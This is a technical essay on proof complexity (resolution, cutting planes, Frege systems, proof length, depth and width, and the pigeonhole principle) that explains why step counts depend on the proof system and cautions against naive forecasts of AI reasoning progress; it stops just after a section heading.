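# Why measured reasoning difficulty depends on the proof system, and what that means for forecasting AI progress

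## Proofs, proof systems and the counting of reasoning steps

Proof complexity, a field of mathematical logic and theoretical computer science, studies how long proofs have to be. Its results bear on the common claim that language models can now handle proofs of, say, 30 steps, and that this number doubles every so many months. The claim uses the step as a unit of measurement, but what counts as one step depends on the rules of the proof, so different rules give different counts for the same theorem. For some families of theorems, the gap between the counts under two sets of rules grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

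Published claims differ in what they count. Ward, Gould and Woodruff report in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without writing out any reasoning has doubled roughly every year. They measure length in human working time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* counts steps. The experimenters gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task needed, so that the models only had to carry out the plan, and measured how far each one got. *AI Hedonic Treadmill*, a blog post about the paper, gives some of the scores from 2025: DeepSeek V3 struggled with two steps, DeepSeek's R1 managed 200, and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. These scores are comparable because the experimenters decided beforehand what counted as one step, which nobody has done for reasoning in general.

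### What counts as a proof

The usual starting point is a definition from *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979). It concerns propositional logic, in which statements are built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". A tautology is a formula that is true however its variables are set, such as "A or not A". A proof system for tautologies is in effect a fast checker that takes a formula and a string of symbols offered as its proof, and accepts or rejects the pair. The checker must accept at least one string for every tautology and none for any other formula. It must also run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or the cube.

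Cook and Reckhow defined a proof system as a function *f*, computable in polynomial time, that maps strings onto the set of tautologies. If *f*(*x*) = *y*, then *x* is a proof of *y*. Strings that are not proper proofs map to some fixed tautology, so every output is still a tautology.

The speed requirement applies only to checking, and the time allowed depends on the length of the proof. As *Algebraic Proof Complexity* (2016) points out, the proof may be much longer than the formula it proves. A full truth table qualifies as a proof, although a formula with 30 variables needs a table of more than a billion rows. The definition puts very few limits on what a proof looks like. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) lists algebraic calculations, integer programming and proofs inside a whole mathematical theory as examples.

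With a definition this broad, we can't say how long the proof of A is without specifying the proof system. The lecture notes *Proof Complexity Notes* therefore state the field's basic question as how long the shortest proof of a given true statement is in a given proof system.

### Resolution, cutting planes and Frege systems

Resolution is a weak proof system with a single rule. It works on clauses, which are variables or negated variables strung together with "or". From "A or B" and "not A or C", the rule infers "B or C". Resolution proves things by refutation: it shows that a set of clauses cannot all be true by deriving the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true. Take three statements: the alarm is on (A); the alarm is off or the door is locked (not A or B); the door is not locked (not B). The refutation goes like this:

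1. A (premise)
2. not A or B (premise)
3. not B (premise)
4. B (from 1 and 2)
5. the empty clause (from 3 and 4)

A resolution refutation that derives two clauses from three premises has two steps if we count uses of the resolution rule. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) counts every clause, including the premises, which gives five. Resolution matters in practice because the most successful SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a propositional formula can be made true, in effect search for resolution refutations.

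Cutting planes is a proof system in which each line is an inequality with whole-number coefficients. A variable has the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so the clause "A or B or not C" becomes A + B + (1 − C) ≥ 1. The rules allow using the fact that each variable lies between 0 and 1, adding two inequalities, and multiplying an inequality by a positive whole number. They also allow dividing an inequality by a common factor of its coefficients and rounding the constant on the right up to a whole number. A refutation ends in the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

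For example, suppose that at least one variable in each pair among A, B and C is true. Adding A + B ≥ 1, B + C ≥ 1 and A + C ≥ 1 gives 2A + 2B + 2C ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 gives A + B + C ≥ 1.5, and rounding up the right side gives A + B + C ≥ 2, so at least two of the three are true. This conclusion would not follow without rounding, because setting all three variables to one half satisfies the original inequalities. Nordström (2015) attributes the power of cutting planes to this rule in *On the Interplay Between Proof Complexity and SAT Solving*. Inequalities are also compact. "At least three of these six are true" takes one inequality, but 15 clauses without new variables (Buss and Nordström).

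A Frege system is an ordinary textbook system of propositional logic. Each line of a proof can be any formula, with connectives nested to any depth. The typical rule is modus ponens, which allows one to infer B from A and "if A then B". The system also has a few axiom schemes, which are templates such as "if A, then if B then A" where any formulas can replace A and B. Cook and Reckhow define a Frege system as any finite set of sound rules of this kind that can derive every logical consequence of given premises. An extended Frege system also allows a new symbol to stand for a formula in the rest of the proof. These symbols can be defined using earlier ones, which keeps formulas short that would otherwise grow exponentially. According to Krajíček, moving from a Frege system to an extended one is roughly equivalent to counting the lines of a Frege proof instead of its symbols.

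### When two systems count as equally strong

One proof system simulates another if every proof of size *s* in the second can be turned into a proof of the same statement in the first with at most polynomial growth, meaning a size of at most *s*<sup>*c*</sup> for some fixed *c*. A stricter version, p-simulation, also requires a fast procedure for the translation. Cutting planes simulates resolution step by step, and Frege systems simulate cutting planes. Resolution does not simulate cutting planes, because some formulas with short cutting planes proofs have only exponentially long resolution proofs.

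Any two Frege systems simulate each other, and the argument is short when the two systems, F and G, use the same connectives. F has only a handful of rules, and each is a valid inference, so G has a derivation of it. Replacing each use of a rule in an F-proof with the matching derivation gives a G-proof, and the number of lines grows by at most a constant factor. The choice between textbook Frege systems therefore makes little difference to proof length.

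The theory accepts polynomial growth, which can turn 30 steps into 900, because Cook and Reckhow wanted to know whether any system has short proofs of all tautologies. Polynomial growth doesn't change the answer, because if one system has polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies, so does every system that simulates it. A polynomial of a polynomial is also a polynomial, so a simulation of a simulation is still a simulation. That lets theorists sort systems into classes and ignore details of notation. This tolerance is much too generous for forecasting. If one step count is the square of another, doubling the smaller count quadruples the larger one, yet the two count as equivalent in the theory.

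Cook and Reckhow showed that a proof system with polynomial-length proofs of every tautology exists if and only if NP = coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence, and coNP is the class of questions whose "no" answers do.

Most researchers think such a system is unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out. A proof that no such system exists would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The original problem remains open, and a researcher quoted by 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, expects that solving it will require new mathematical methods. Results about particular weak systems, such as resolution, can be proved without solving it.

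### The shortest proof, the search for it and what a model writes

People who describe a model's "30-step proof" can easily confuse the length of the shortest proof, the work of finding a proof, and the amount of text the model writes before it answers.

The length of a statement's shortest proof in a given proof system is a mathematical fact, whether or not anyone has looked for the proof. Most theorems in proof complexity are about this length. It also sets a lower bound on search time, because a program that has to produce a proof in that system needs at least enough time to write the shortest one down.

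The existence of a short proof does not guarantee that a solver will find it quickly. Adding new names to resolution, as extended Frege does, makes some proofs exponentially shorter, and solver designers would like to use those proofs. But Buss and Nordström explain that nobody has good heuristics for choosing which formulas to name, so most solvers don't add names. They describe a similar problem with solvers that work with inequalities, which can be fast when a problem is given as inequalities but take exponential time when the same problem is given as clauses, because their method then does no more than resolution. Proof length is also a poor guide to solving time for formulas that *can* be made true, since a solver might find the right values immediately.

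A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers, is even further from a formal proof. No fixed set of rules limits what one line may contain. A line can compress a page of algebra or repeat the previous line, and the model may do some of the work without writing it down. Models solved the tasks that Ward and colleagues studied with no written reasoning, so a count of written steps would put the difficulty of those tasks at zero.

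There is only weak evidence that the length of a model's reasoning text can serve as a rough gauge of difficulty. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) found some correlation between length and difficulty on problems close to the training data, but none on problems with a different structure. Its authors suspect that length partly reflects approximate recall of training examples. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared reasoning length with the time people took on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles with records of human attempts. Across five reasoning models, the rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.30, where 1 would mean that both measures put the puzzles in the same order. The relation is real but loose, and human response time is itself only a proxy for difficulty.

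Output length can also hide a change in how a model computes. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how directly models' internal states moved from start to finish as they generated text. On competitive programming problems, the paths became less direct with difficulty in every model. A difference between reasoning models and comparable models without reasoning training appeared only after correcting for output length. The effect was weaker in other subjects. Two models might therefore write equally long answers to a harder problem even though only one has changed how it computes.

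### Longer problems than those in training

Length generalization is success on problems that need more steps than those seen in training. It matters to forecasters because extending a trend in step counts usually means predicting performance on problems longer than any that models have solved so far. If a model has learned a procedure that it can repeat, a longer problem mainly gives it more chances to make an error. A small gain in accuracy per step can then produce a large gain in length, which is the central argument of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If the model has instead learned something tied to the lengths it trained on, the trend could break just past them. The paper's results do not fully match either case. Larger models carried out many more steps even where small ones were almost perfect on a single step, but accuracy per step also fell as the steps went on.

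The definition has the proof system built into it, too. A problem "needs more steps" only under some set of rules, and a problem that is longer than anything in training by one count may be no longer by another. Anyone who has to judge a claim about 30 steps and a doubling time therefore needs to ask:

1. What did the researchers count: lines, depth, the size of the lines, or the effort of search?
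2. Which inferences could pass as a single step, and how far would the count move under other rules?
3. Did lemmas, definitions or automated tools do part of the work inside a step?
4. Does the count predict which problems language models get wrong?
5. What happened on problems longer than those in training, and why did the failures occur?
6. Would the trend keep its shape on a different difficulty scale?
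7. If the scale is human working time, which of these problems does that remove, and what new ones come with it?
8. Is there a measure of difficulty that depends less on the choice of proof system?
9. How much of the forecast is left once those answers are in?

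## What a step count measures: length, depth, width and search

A claim that a model can handle 30-step proofs might refer to the total number of steps, or to the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. It might also refer to a 30-step proof of a statement that has a much shorter proof. These numbers can differ greatly even under the same rules of inference.

### Length and depth

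Suppose A<sub>0</sub> is true and eight implications lead from it to A<sub>8</sub>: if A<sub>0</sub> then A<sub>1</sub>, if A<sub>1</sub> then A<sub>2</sub>, and so on. The obvious proof applies them one at a time and reaches A<sub>8</sub> after eight steps. Each step uses the result of the one before, so the proof depth, the number of steps on the longest path from a premise to the conclusion, is also eight.

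Another proof joins the implications before applying them. From "if A<sub>0</sub> then A<sub>1</sub>" and "if A<sub>1</sub> then A<sub>2</sub>" it infers "if A<sub>0</sub> then A<sub>2</sub>". Four such steps turn the eight implications into four, two more turn the four into two, and another leaves "if A<sub>0</sub> then A<sub>8</sub>". A last step applies this to A<sub>0</sub>. The total is 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 steps, the same as before. But the four joins in the first round don't depend on one another, and neither do the two in the second. The longest path runs through three joins and the final application, so the depth is only four.

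Neither number can be lower if each step combines two statements into one. A<sub>8</sub> follows only from all nine premises together, and combining nine statements takes at least eight steps. A proof of depth three can use at most 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 premises, so the depth must be at least four.

With 2<sup>*k*</sup> implications, both proofs take 2<sup>*k*</sup> steps. The proof that applies the implications one at a time has depth 2<sup>*k*</sup>, and the proof that joins them first has depth *k* + 1. For 64 implications, the depths are 64 and 7. Going from 8 implications to 64 multiplies the length of both proofs by eight but adds only three to the smaller depth.

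Resolution permits both proofs. It represents "if A then B" as the clause "not A or B", and its one rule can join two implications or apply one. The shallowest resolution proof therefore has depth four, although someone who labels the problem by counting its links would record eight.

Length is the total amount of work, while depth is the time the work would take if any number of helpers could share it. *Extremely Deep Proofs* (Fleming, Pitassi and Robere, 2021) treats depth as a measure of how far the algorithms behind a proof system can run in parallel. Some language model benchmarks report depth, and the section on longer problems discusses their results.

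### Using a result twice

Now take a problem with ten levels that starts from a known fact, F<sub>0</sub>. At each level, two implications lead from the current fact to two intermediate results, P and Q. A third implication leads from P and Q together to the next fact. A step applies one of these implications to facts already proved.

If a proof can reuse earlier results, each level takes three steps, which derive P, then Q, then the next fact, so all ten levels take 30 steps.

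Suppose instead that the proof has to derive a result afresh every time it uses it. Let *T*(*k*) be the number of steps needed to reach level *k*. Deriving P takes *T*(*k* − 1) steps to reach the previous level and one step more. Deriving Q takes the same number again, because the proof can't go back to the fact it has already derived. One final step combines P and Q. So

*T*(*k*) = 2*T*(*k* − 1) + 3, with *T*(0) = 0.

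The first few values are 3, 9, 21 and 45. Adding 3 to both sides shows that *T*(*k*) + 3 doubles at every level, starting from 3, so *T*(*k*) = 3(2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1). Ten levels therefore take 3(2<sup>10</sup> − 1) = 3,069 steps. The ban on reuse makes the proof about a hundred times longer, but the depth is 20 in both cases, since the longest path goes through two steps at each level.

Logicians call a proof without reuse tree-like, because the branches in its diagram never rejoin. The huge count for this problem depends on both the ban on reuse and what qualifies as a step. If a step may join implications, as in the chain above, two steps per level produce "if F<sub>0</sub> then F<sub>1</sub>", "if F<sub>1</sub> then F<sub>2</sub>" and so on. Ten more steps apply these one after another. The total is again 30, and the proof uses every derived result exactly once.

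For some formulas, no such trick works in resolution. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near optimal separation of tree-like and general resolution*, constructed formulas of size *n* that have refutations of length proportional to *n*, but whose tree-like refutations all have length at least exponential in *n*/log *n*. They also proved that the gap cannot get much wider. A formula whose shortest refutation has length *S* always has a tree-like refutation of length at most exponential in *S* log log *S*/log *S*.

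DPLL, the classic backtracking method for SAT, picks a variable, tries one value and then tries the other. Buss and Nordström explain that its runs on unsatisfiable formulas correspond exactly to a kind of tree-like refutation. Modern solvers record a new clause when they reach a dead end and can reuse that clause later. Counting the nodes in a search tree and counting the recorded clauses could give very different numbers for the same formula.

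The same goes for a language model's written reasoning. A model that has written down F<sub>3</sub> can refer back to it, so its answer to the ten-level problem might take 30 lines. A benchmark that stores each solution as a tree and counts the nodes that apply a rule would label the same problem as 3,069 steps.

### Width: how much a line has to carry

Width measures how complicated the lines of a proof get, which length and depth do not reflect. In resolution, the width of a clause is the number of variables and negated variables in it, so "A or not B or C" has width three. The width of a proof is the width of its widest clause.

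*A trade-off between length and width in resolution* (Thapen, 2014) connects width to memory through a game. One player asks the other for the values of variables and tries to catch them contradicting the premises. The questioner may forget old answers to free memory. If the questioner can always win while remembering at most *w* values at a time, the premises have a refutation of width *w*.

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson found a relation between width and size, where size means the number of clauses in a proof. Take a formula with *n* variables whose clauses have width at most *k*, and suppose that it has a refutation of size *S*. As Thapen gives the theorem, the formula then also has a refutation of width at most

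*k* + √(*n* log *S*).

So if a formula has a short refutation, it also has a fairly narrow one. In the proof, a clause is fat if its width is more than some number *d*. There are 2*n* variables and negated variables, so at least one of them appears in a fraction *d*/(2*n*) or more of the fat clauses. Setting it to true makes every clause that contains it true, and those clauses drop out of the refutation. If the refutation has *S* clauses, no fat ones remain after about (2*n*/*d*) log *S* rounds.

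The proof must also handle the opposite assumption in each round, and combining the two cases adds one to the width. The final width is therefore roughly *d* plus the number of rounds, not counting the width of the original clauses. Setting *d* near √(*n* log *S*) gives the theorem up to a constant factor. Narrowing a proof can make it much longer because every round splits the work into two cases that each need their own refutation.

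The theorem is most useful in reverse. *Narrow Proofs May Be Maximally Long* (2014) states that if a formula with clauses of width three has no refutation narrower than *w*, then every refutation has size at least 2<sup>Ω(*w*²/*n*)</sup>. The Ω means the exponent is *w*²/*n* up to a constant factor. If that factor is 1, and a formula with 10,000 variables requires width 1,000, then every refutation has at least 2<sup>100</sup> clauses, more than a million trillion trillion. If the formula requires only width 100, the exponent is 1 and the bound is two clauses, too small to be useful.

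*On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) credits this approach with simplifying essentially all earlier lower bounds for resolution, because width is often easier to analyze than size. But mathematicians needed a different technique for some formulas that are hard for resolution. *A Combinatorial Characterization of Resolution Width* reports that Bonet and Galesi proved the relation between width and size is tight.

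A proof might not be able to be short and narrow at once. Thapen's example has nodes arranged in levels, with each node pointing to one on the level below. A node can have any of *m* colors, and the formula combines three claims:

- The starting node at the top has no color.
- A node has every color that the node it points to has.
- Every node on the bottom level has at least one color.

These can't all be true, because following the pointers down from the start leads to a node with a color, and that color must carry back up to the start. The short refutation works up from the bottom, showing level by level that every node has some color. Its clauses are wide because they have to list all *m* possible colors. A narrow refutation can follow the pointers down, record the path, and carry a single color back up. But it has to treat every possible path separately, and the number of paths grows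 exponentially with the number of levels. Thapen proved that, for suitable numbers of levels and nodes, every refutation of width less than *m* has exponential length.

In the other direction, a refutation of width *w* never needs more than *n*<sup>O(*w*)</sup> clauses, since there are only that many clauses of that width. Thapen notes that some formulas need about that many.

These results are about resolution, but step counts often leave out the same information. A count of "30 steps" doesn't show whether the hardest line depends on three earlier facts or three hundred.

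### Short proofs that have to be deep

In the chain of implications, regrouping the steps reduced the depth without adding to the length. That is not always possible.

If length doesn't matter, resolution can always keep the depth down to *n*, the number of variables, by splitting into cases on one variable after another. This may take around 2<sup>*n*</sup> clauses. Fleming, Pitassi and Robere showed that short refutations sometimes have to be much deeper than *n*, in both resolution and cutting planes. They constructed formulas, controlled by a parameter *c*, that have refutations of size *n*<sup>O(*c*)</sup>, but every refutation has depth roughly *n*<sup>*c*</sup> unless its size is close to exponential.

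Buss and Thapen (2024), in *A Simple Supercritical Tradeoff between Size and Height in Resolution*, found a simpler example. Their formula describes a grid in which each node is true or false. The top left node is false, and each false node forces a node in the next row to be false, with the same function on the columns choosing that node in every row. The formula also says that every node in the bottom row is true, so these conditions can't all hold. The short refutation works through the grid one row at a time, so it gets deeper as the number of rows grows.

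To make the depth exceed the number of variables, Buss and Thapen built a very tall grid from few variables. They wrote each row number in digits and, for each column, used one variable for each possible digit in each position. Similarly, a three-digit counter can show 1,000 numbers with only 30 digit symbols, ten for each position.

For a parameter *m*, one version of the formula has on the order of *m*<sup>2</sup> variables and a refutation of size about *m*<sup>5</sup>. Every refutation with fewer than 2<sup>*m*^(1/4)</sup> clauses has depth at least *m*<sup>3</sup>, so some path through the proof must resolve on the same variable repeatedly. However, the theorem rules nothing out until the formula is very large. Ignoring constant factors, 2<sup>*m*^(1/4)</sup> does not exceed *m*<sup>5</sup> until *m* is about 400 million.

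In that example the depth exceeds the number of variables but not the size of the formula, which has about *m*<sup>5</sup> clauses. De Rezende, Fleming and colleagues (2024) removed this limitation in *Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler–Leman*. They call a trade-off "truly supercritical" if the required depth exceeds the general upper bound even when measured against the size of the formula. Some of their formulas have polynomial-size resolution refutations. In both resolution and cutting planes, any refutation of these formulas no longer than the 1.4th power of the shortest one's length has depth at least the 2.4th power of the formula's size.

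*Supercritical Tradeoffs for Monotone Circuits* (2024) gives formulas with an even more severe trade-off between length and depth. These formulas have resolution refutations of size *n*<sup>O(log *n*)</sup>, which is slightly more than polynomial, but every resolution refutation of polynomial depth has exponential size. In *Supercritical Tradeoff Between Size and Depth for Resolution over Parities*, Itsykson and Knop (2026) extended this kind of trade-off to a stronger system that can also reason about whether a sum is odd or even. To their knowledge, it was the first such trade-off in a system for which nobody had yet proved a superpolynomial lower bound on size.

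Frege systems behave more like the chain of implications. Fleming and colleagues point out that any Frege proof of size *s* can be rearranged to have depth proportional to log *s* with little growth in size. A count of 1,000 steps therefore gives some idea of the depth a Frege proof would need, but very little idea of the depth a short resolution proof would need.

Extreme depth might also help explain why people overlook short proofs. A Tseitin formula describes a graph in which each edge is either on or off, and specifies for each node whether the number of its edges that are on is odd or even. Every edge touches two nodes, so the counts for all nodes must add up to an even number, but the formula requires an odd total. The original 1973 paper on cutting planes conjectured that these formulas are hard for that system, but in 2020 Dadush and Tiwari found short cutting planes refutations,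 of quasi-polynomial size. De Rezende and colleagues note that these proofs are far deeper than the number of variables. If all short proofs of the Tseitin formulas are that deep, which researchers have not proved, this would partly explain why they took so long to find.

### Short proofs that are hard to find

Short proofs can be hard to find even in plain resolution, which doesn't involve choosing new names. In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) proved that unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find resolution refutations in time polynomial in *r* + *s*, where *r* is the size of the formula and *s* is the length of its shortest refutation. This time limit is lenient, because it allows an algorithm to take extremely long on formulas whose shortest refutations are extremely long.

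They did this by translating an arbitrary SAT problem F into a new formula G of size *r*. If F can be made true, G has a refutation of polynomial length, only slightly longer than *r*. Otherwise, G has no refutation shorter than about 2<sup>√*r*</sup>. An algorithm that met the standard could therefore solve any SAT problem. One would run it on G for as long as it needs to find a short refutation, then check whether it had found one.

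The formula G is a modified version of the claim "F has a refutation with at most a certain number of lines". If some assignment of values makes F true, this claim is easy to refute, because the assignment makes each line of the supposed refutation true in turn, so the last line cannot be the empty clause. If there is no such assignment, F has refutations, and the claim can be refuted only by showing that they are all too long, which is hard to prove in resolution.

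Even the length of the shortest refutation is hard to determine. Atserias and Müller showed that estimating it to within a factor of 2<sup>*r*^(1/2 − ε)</sup> is NP-hard for any ε greater than zero. *On the Complexity of Finding Narrow Proofs* (2012) shows that deciding whether a formula has a refutation of a given width is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time method can solve the general problem, whether or not P = NP.

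Reuse makes proofs shorter but seems to make them harder to find relative to their length. Atserias and Müller describe a known algorithm that finds tree-like refutations in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial time. They show that no algorithm can do the same for resolution with reuse unless every problem in NP can be solved in quasi-polynomial time. A method based on the size-width relation searches for narrow refutations first and takes time *n*<sup>O(√(*n* log *s*))</sup>.

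Stronger proof systems don't remove the problem. Atserias and Müller also recount earlier results that efficient proof search in extended Frege systems would break RSA encryption, and that efficient proof search in Frege systems would break Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

These hardness results concern the worst case. Buss and Nordström report that SAT solvers routinely handle practical problems with hundreds of thousands or millions of variables but cannot solve specially constructed formulas with a few hundred. The results therefore don't imply that the problems people care about are hard, though under standard assumptions they rule out any general rule for calculating search effort from proof length. A solver's conflict count measures search effort more directly than proof length does, and a later section examines whether it predicts language models' errors.

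### What to ask about a reported count

When a researcher reports that a problem takes 30 steps, that number may be the length of one particular proof rather than the shortest one. Suppose a program generates test problems by building a chain of implications from A<sub>0</sub> to A<sub>8</sub> and adding other implications as distractors. If one of the distractors is "if A<sub>1</sub> then A<sub>7</sub>", the problem has a three-step proof: A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>7</sub>, A<sub>8</sub>. The program would still label it an eight-step problem, and a model that solved it would get credit for eight steps.

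For simple chains, a standard shortest-path algorithm finds such shortcuts. With richer rules, finding the shortest proof can be infeasible, and the number of steps in a proof written by the generator, a person or a model is then only an upper bound on the minimum. Researchers who looked for shorter proofs should report how they searched and which rules they allowed.

A step count also depends on whether the proof could reuse results it had already derived. Two benchmarks with different rules on reuse can't be put on the same scale, even if both count "steps".

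Finally, the number might be a length or a depth. If each step combines two statements, a proof of depth 30 has at least 30 steps. If it is tree-like, it can have up to 2<sup>30</sup> − 1, which is more than a billion.

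## How the rules of inference change the length of a proof: the pigeonhole principle

The pigeonhole principle states that *n* + 1 pigeons cannot fit into *n* holes unless two share a hole. This is a single step in ordinary mathematics, but its proof in propositional logic can be short or extremely long, depending on the rules of inference.

### The formula

For each pigeon *i* and hole *j*, let the variable *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> be true if pigeon *i* is in hole *j*. The formula has two kinds of clauses:

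- For each pigeon, one clause puts it in some hole: "*x*<sub>*i*1</sub> or *x*<sub>*i*2</sub> or … or *x*<sub>*in*</sub>".
- For each hole and each pair of pigeons, one clause keeps at least one of them out of that hole: "not *x*<sub>*ij*</sub> or not *x*<sub>*kj*</sub>".

With seven holes, there are 8 × 7 = 56 variables. There are eight clauses of the first kind and 7 × 28 = 196 of the second, so 204 in total.

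A refutation has to use every clause, because without a pigeon's own clause that pigeon could be left without a hole, and without one of the pair clauses those two pigeons could share a hole. Each resolution step combines two clauses into one, so a resolution refutation for seven holes, which starts from 204 clauses, takes at least 203 steps.

### A long proof in resolution

Resolution can refute the formula by deriving clauses of the form "at least one of the first *k* pigeons is in one of the holes in S", where S is any set of *n* − *k* + 1 holes. These are true because the first *k* pigeons can't all fit into the *k* − 1 holes outside S. When *k* is 1, S contains every hole and the clause is a premise. When *k* is *n* + 1, S is empty and so is the clause, which completes the refutation.

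To go from *k* pigeons to *k* + 1, take a set S of *n* − *k* holes. Pigeon *k* + 1 is either in S or in one of the *k* holes outside it. If it is in an outside hole *j*, none of the first *k* pigeons is in *j*, so by the earlier clause for S together with *j*, one of them is in S. Ruling out hole *j* for the first *k* pigeons takes *k* steps, and combining the result with what is known about pigeon *k* + 1 takes one more. There are *k* outside holes, so deriving the new clause takes *k*(*k* + 1) steps.

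The proof needs one such clause for every subset of the holes. With *n* holes, it takes *n*(*n* + 3)2<sup>*n*−2</sup> steps in total, which is 2,240 for seven holes.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution refutation of the formula has length at least 2<sup>Ω(*n*)</sup>. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, this means the trivial proof is almost the best possible. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) reports that the length remains at least exponential in the cube root of *n* no matter how many pigeons there are.

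Haken's argument is intricate. A simpler one uses a strategy that *Lower bounds for set-blocked clauses proofs* (2024) describes as common. It shows that every refutation contains a complicated clause, and then that a short refutation could be turned into one with no complicated clauses.

The first part looks only at near-solutions, which put *n* of the pigeons into the *n* holes, one in each, and leave one pigeon out. A near-solution breaks only the premise that the left-out pigeon is in some hole. Every hole is full, so "pigeon *i* is not in hole *j*" means the same as "some other pigeon is in hole *j*", and we can rewrite every clause without "not".

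1. For each clause in the refutation, find the smallest group of pigeons whose premises guarantee the clause in every near-solution. A premise needs at most one pigeon. The empty clause needs all *n* + 1, because a near-solution can leave out any one of them.
2. The conclusion of a resolution step needs at most the two groups of its parents put together. The size of the group therefore can't jump from small to *n* + 1, and some clause C needs between one third and two thirds of the pigeons.
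3. Take a pigeon *a* from C's group and a pigeon *b* outside it. Since the group is as small as possible, some near-solution leaves out *a* and makes C false. Now evict *b* and give its hole to *a*. Every pigeon in the group has a hole again, so C must be true. The only variable that has become true is the one that puts *a* in *b*'s old hole, so C has to contain it.
4. This works for every *a* in the group and every *b* outside it. C therefore contains at least 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of all the variables.

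The second part removes large clauses the way the previous section's argument removed fat clauses. Suppose a refutation has fewer than 2<sup>*n*/30</sup> clauses, and call a clause large if it contains at least a tenth of the variables. Some variable then appears in at least a tenth of the large clauses. Setting that variable to true puts its pigeon in its hole, which removes those clauses and leaves a refutation of the same problem with one fewer pigeon and one fewer hole.

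If *n* is large, fewer than *n*/4 of these moves are enough to remove every large clause. But at least three quarters of the holes remain, so by the first part some clause that is left contains at least 2/9 × 9/16 = 1/8 of the original variables. That clause is large, which is a contradiction.

### A short proof in cutting planes

Cutting planes can refute the same formula by counting. The clause that keeps pigeons 1 and 2 from sharing a hole becomes *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> ≤ 1, where the variables omit the hole's number. This inequality uses ≤ instead of the ≥ in the first section, so division rounds the constant down.

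Suppose the proof has already shown that at most one of the first *k* pigeons is in the hole:

*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *x*<sub>*k*</sub> ≤ 1.

To include the next pigeon, multiply this by *k* − 1 and add the *k* premises *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *x*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≤ 1. Every variable now has the coefficient *k*:

*kx*<sub>1</sub> + … + *kx*<sub>*k*+1</sub> ≤ (*k* − 1) + *k* = 2*k* − 1.

Dividing by *k* leaves 2 − 1/*k* on the right, which rounds down to 1. So at most one of the first *k* + 1 pigeons is in the hole.

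The case of two pigeons is a premise, so *n* − 1 rounds cover all *n* + 1 pigeons. Doing this for every hole takes *n*(*n* − 1) divisions. Adding the results for all the holes shows that at most *n* variables are true. Adding the premises that each pigeon is in some hole shows that at least *n* + 1 are true. Together these give the contradiction 0 ≥ 1.

For seven holes, the proof uses 42 divisions. It also uses 203 additions and 35 multiplications, so counting every operation as a step gives 280 steps. The count also depends on how the problem is written. If the premises included a single inequality for each hole limiting it to one pigeon, 14 additions would be enough and the proof would need no divisions.

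### Counts for three to seven holes

Haken's theorem describes how proof length grows with *n*, but benchmark problems have a fixed and usually modest size. For seven holes, the argument above guarantees only 2<sup>7/30</sup>, or about 1.2, clauses. Its bound exceeds the length of the cutting planes proof only when there are more than 800 holes. Better constants would lower that number, but for small problems it's more useful to look at actual proof lengths.

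| Holes | Variables | Clauses | Divisions in cutting planes | All steps in cutting planes | Steps in the resolution proof above | Conflicts in Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 22 | 6 | 30 | 36 | 7 |
| 4 | 20 | 45 | 12 | 64 | 112 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 81 | 20 | 115 | 320 | 157 |
| 6 | 42 | 133 | 30 | 186 | 864 | 888 |
| 7 | 56 | 204 | 42 | 280 | 2,240 | 7,100 |

The last column comes from *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, in which Verma (2026) ran the SAT solver Glucose on one pigeonhole formula of each size as part of an experiment on language models. From three holes to seven, the number of divisions grows sevenfold and the number of conflicts grows about a thousandfold. Each extra hole multiplies the conflicts by more than the last one did, with the factor rising from 4.3 to 8.0, while the factor for divisions falls from 2 to 1.4.

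Conflict counts only approximate proof length. A solver like Glucose typically records a new clause at each conflict, and deriving that clause can take several resolution steps. This is how Glucose could refute the three-hole formula in seven conflicts even though any resolution refutation takes at least 21 steps. With seven holes, the conflict count overstates the length of the shortest proof. Glucose reached 7,100 conflicts although a refutation with 2,240 steps exists, so much of its work was search that a shorter proof would have avoided. Verma also distinguishes conflict counts from proof length, and adds that the count depends on the solver.

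The table shows that the work a real solver does grows faster than the length of the counting proof on formulas with a few dozen variables. It doesn't prove that resolution needs more steps than cutting planes for seven holes, because the shortest resolution refutation has somewhere between 203 and 2,240 steps, and the cutting planes proof has 280.

Some asymptotic results have no effect at practical sizes. The exponential-time hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses of three variables or negated variables each, takes time at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> with *n* variables, for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI disproved it in October 2026 with an algorithm that takes less than exponential time for clauses of any fixed width (*The Exponential Time Refutation*, Computational Complexity, 2026). But Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the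 algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The disproof also doesn't affect Haken's theorem, because it concerns only resolution and doesn't rest on any unproved hypothesis.

### Shorter proofs through new names

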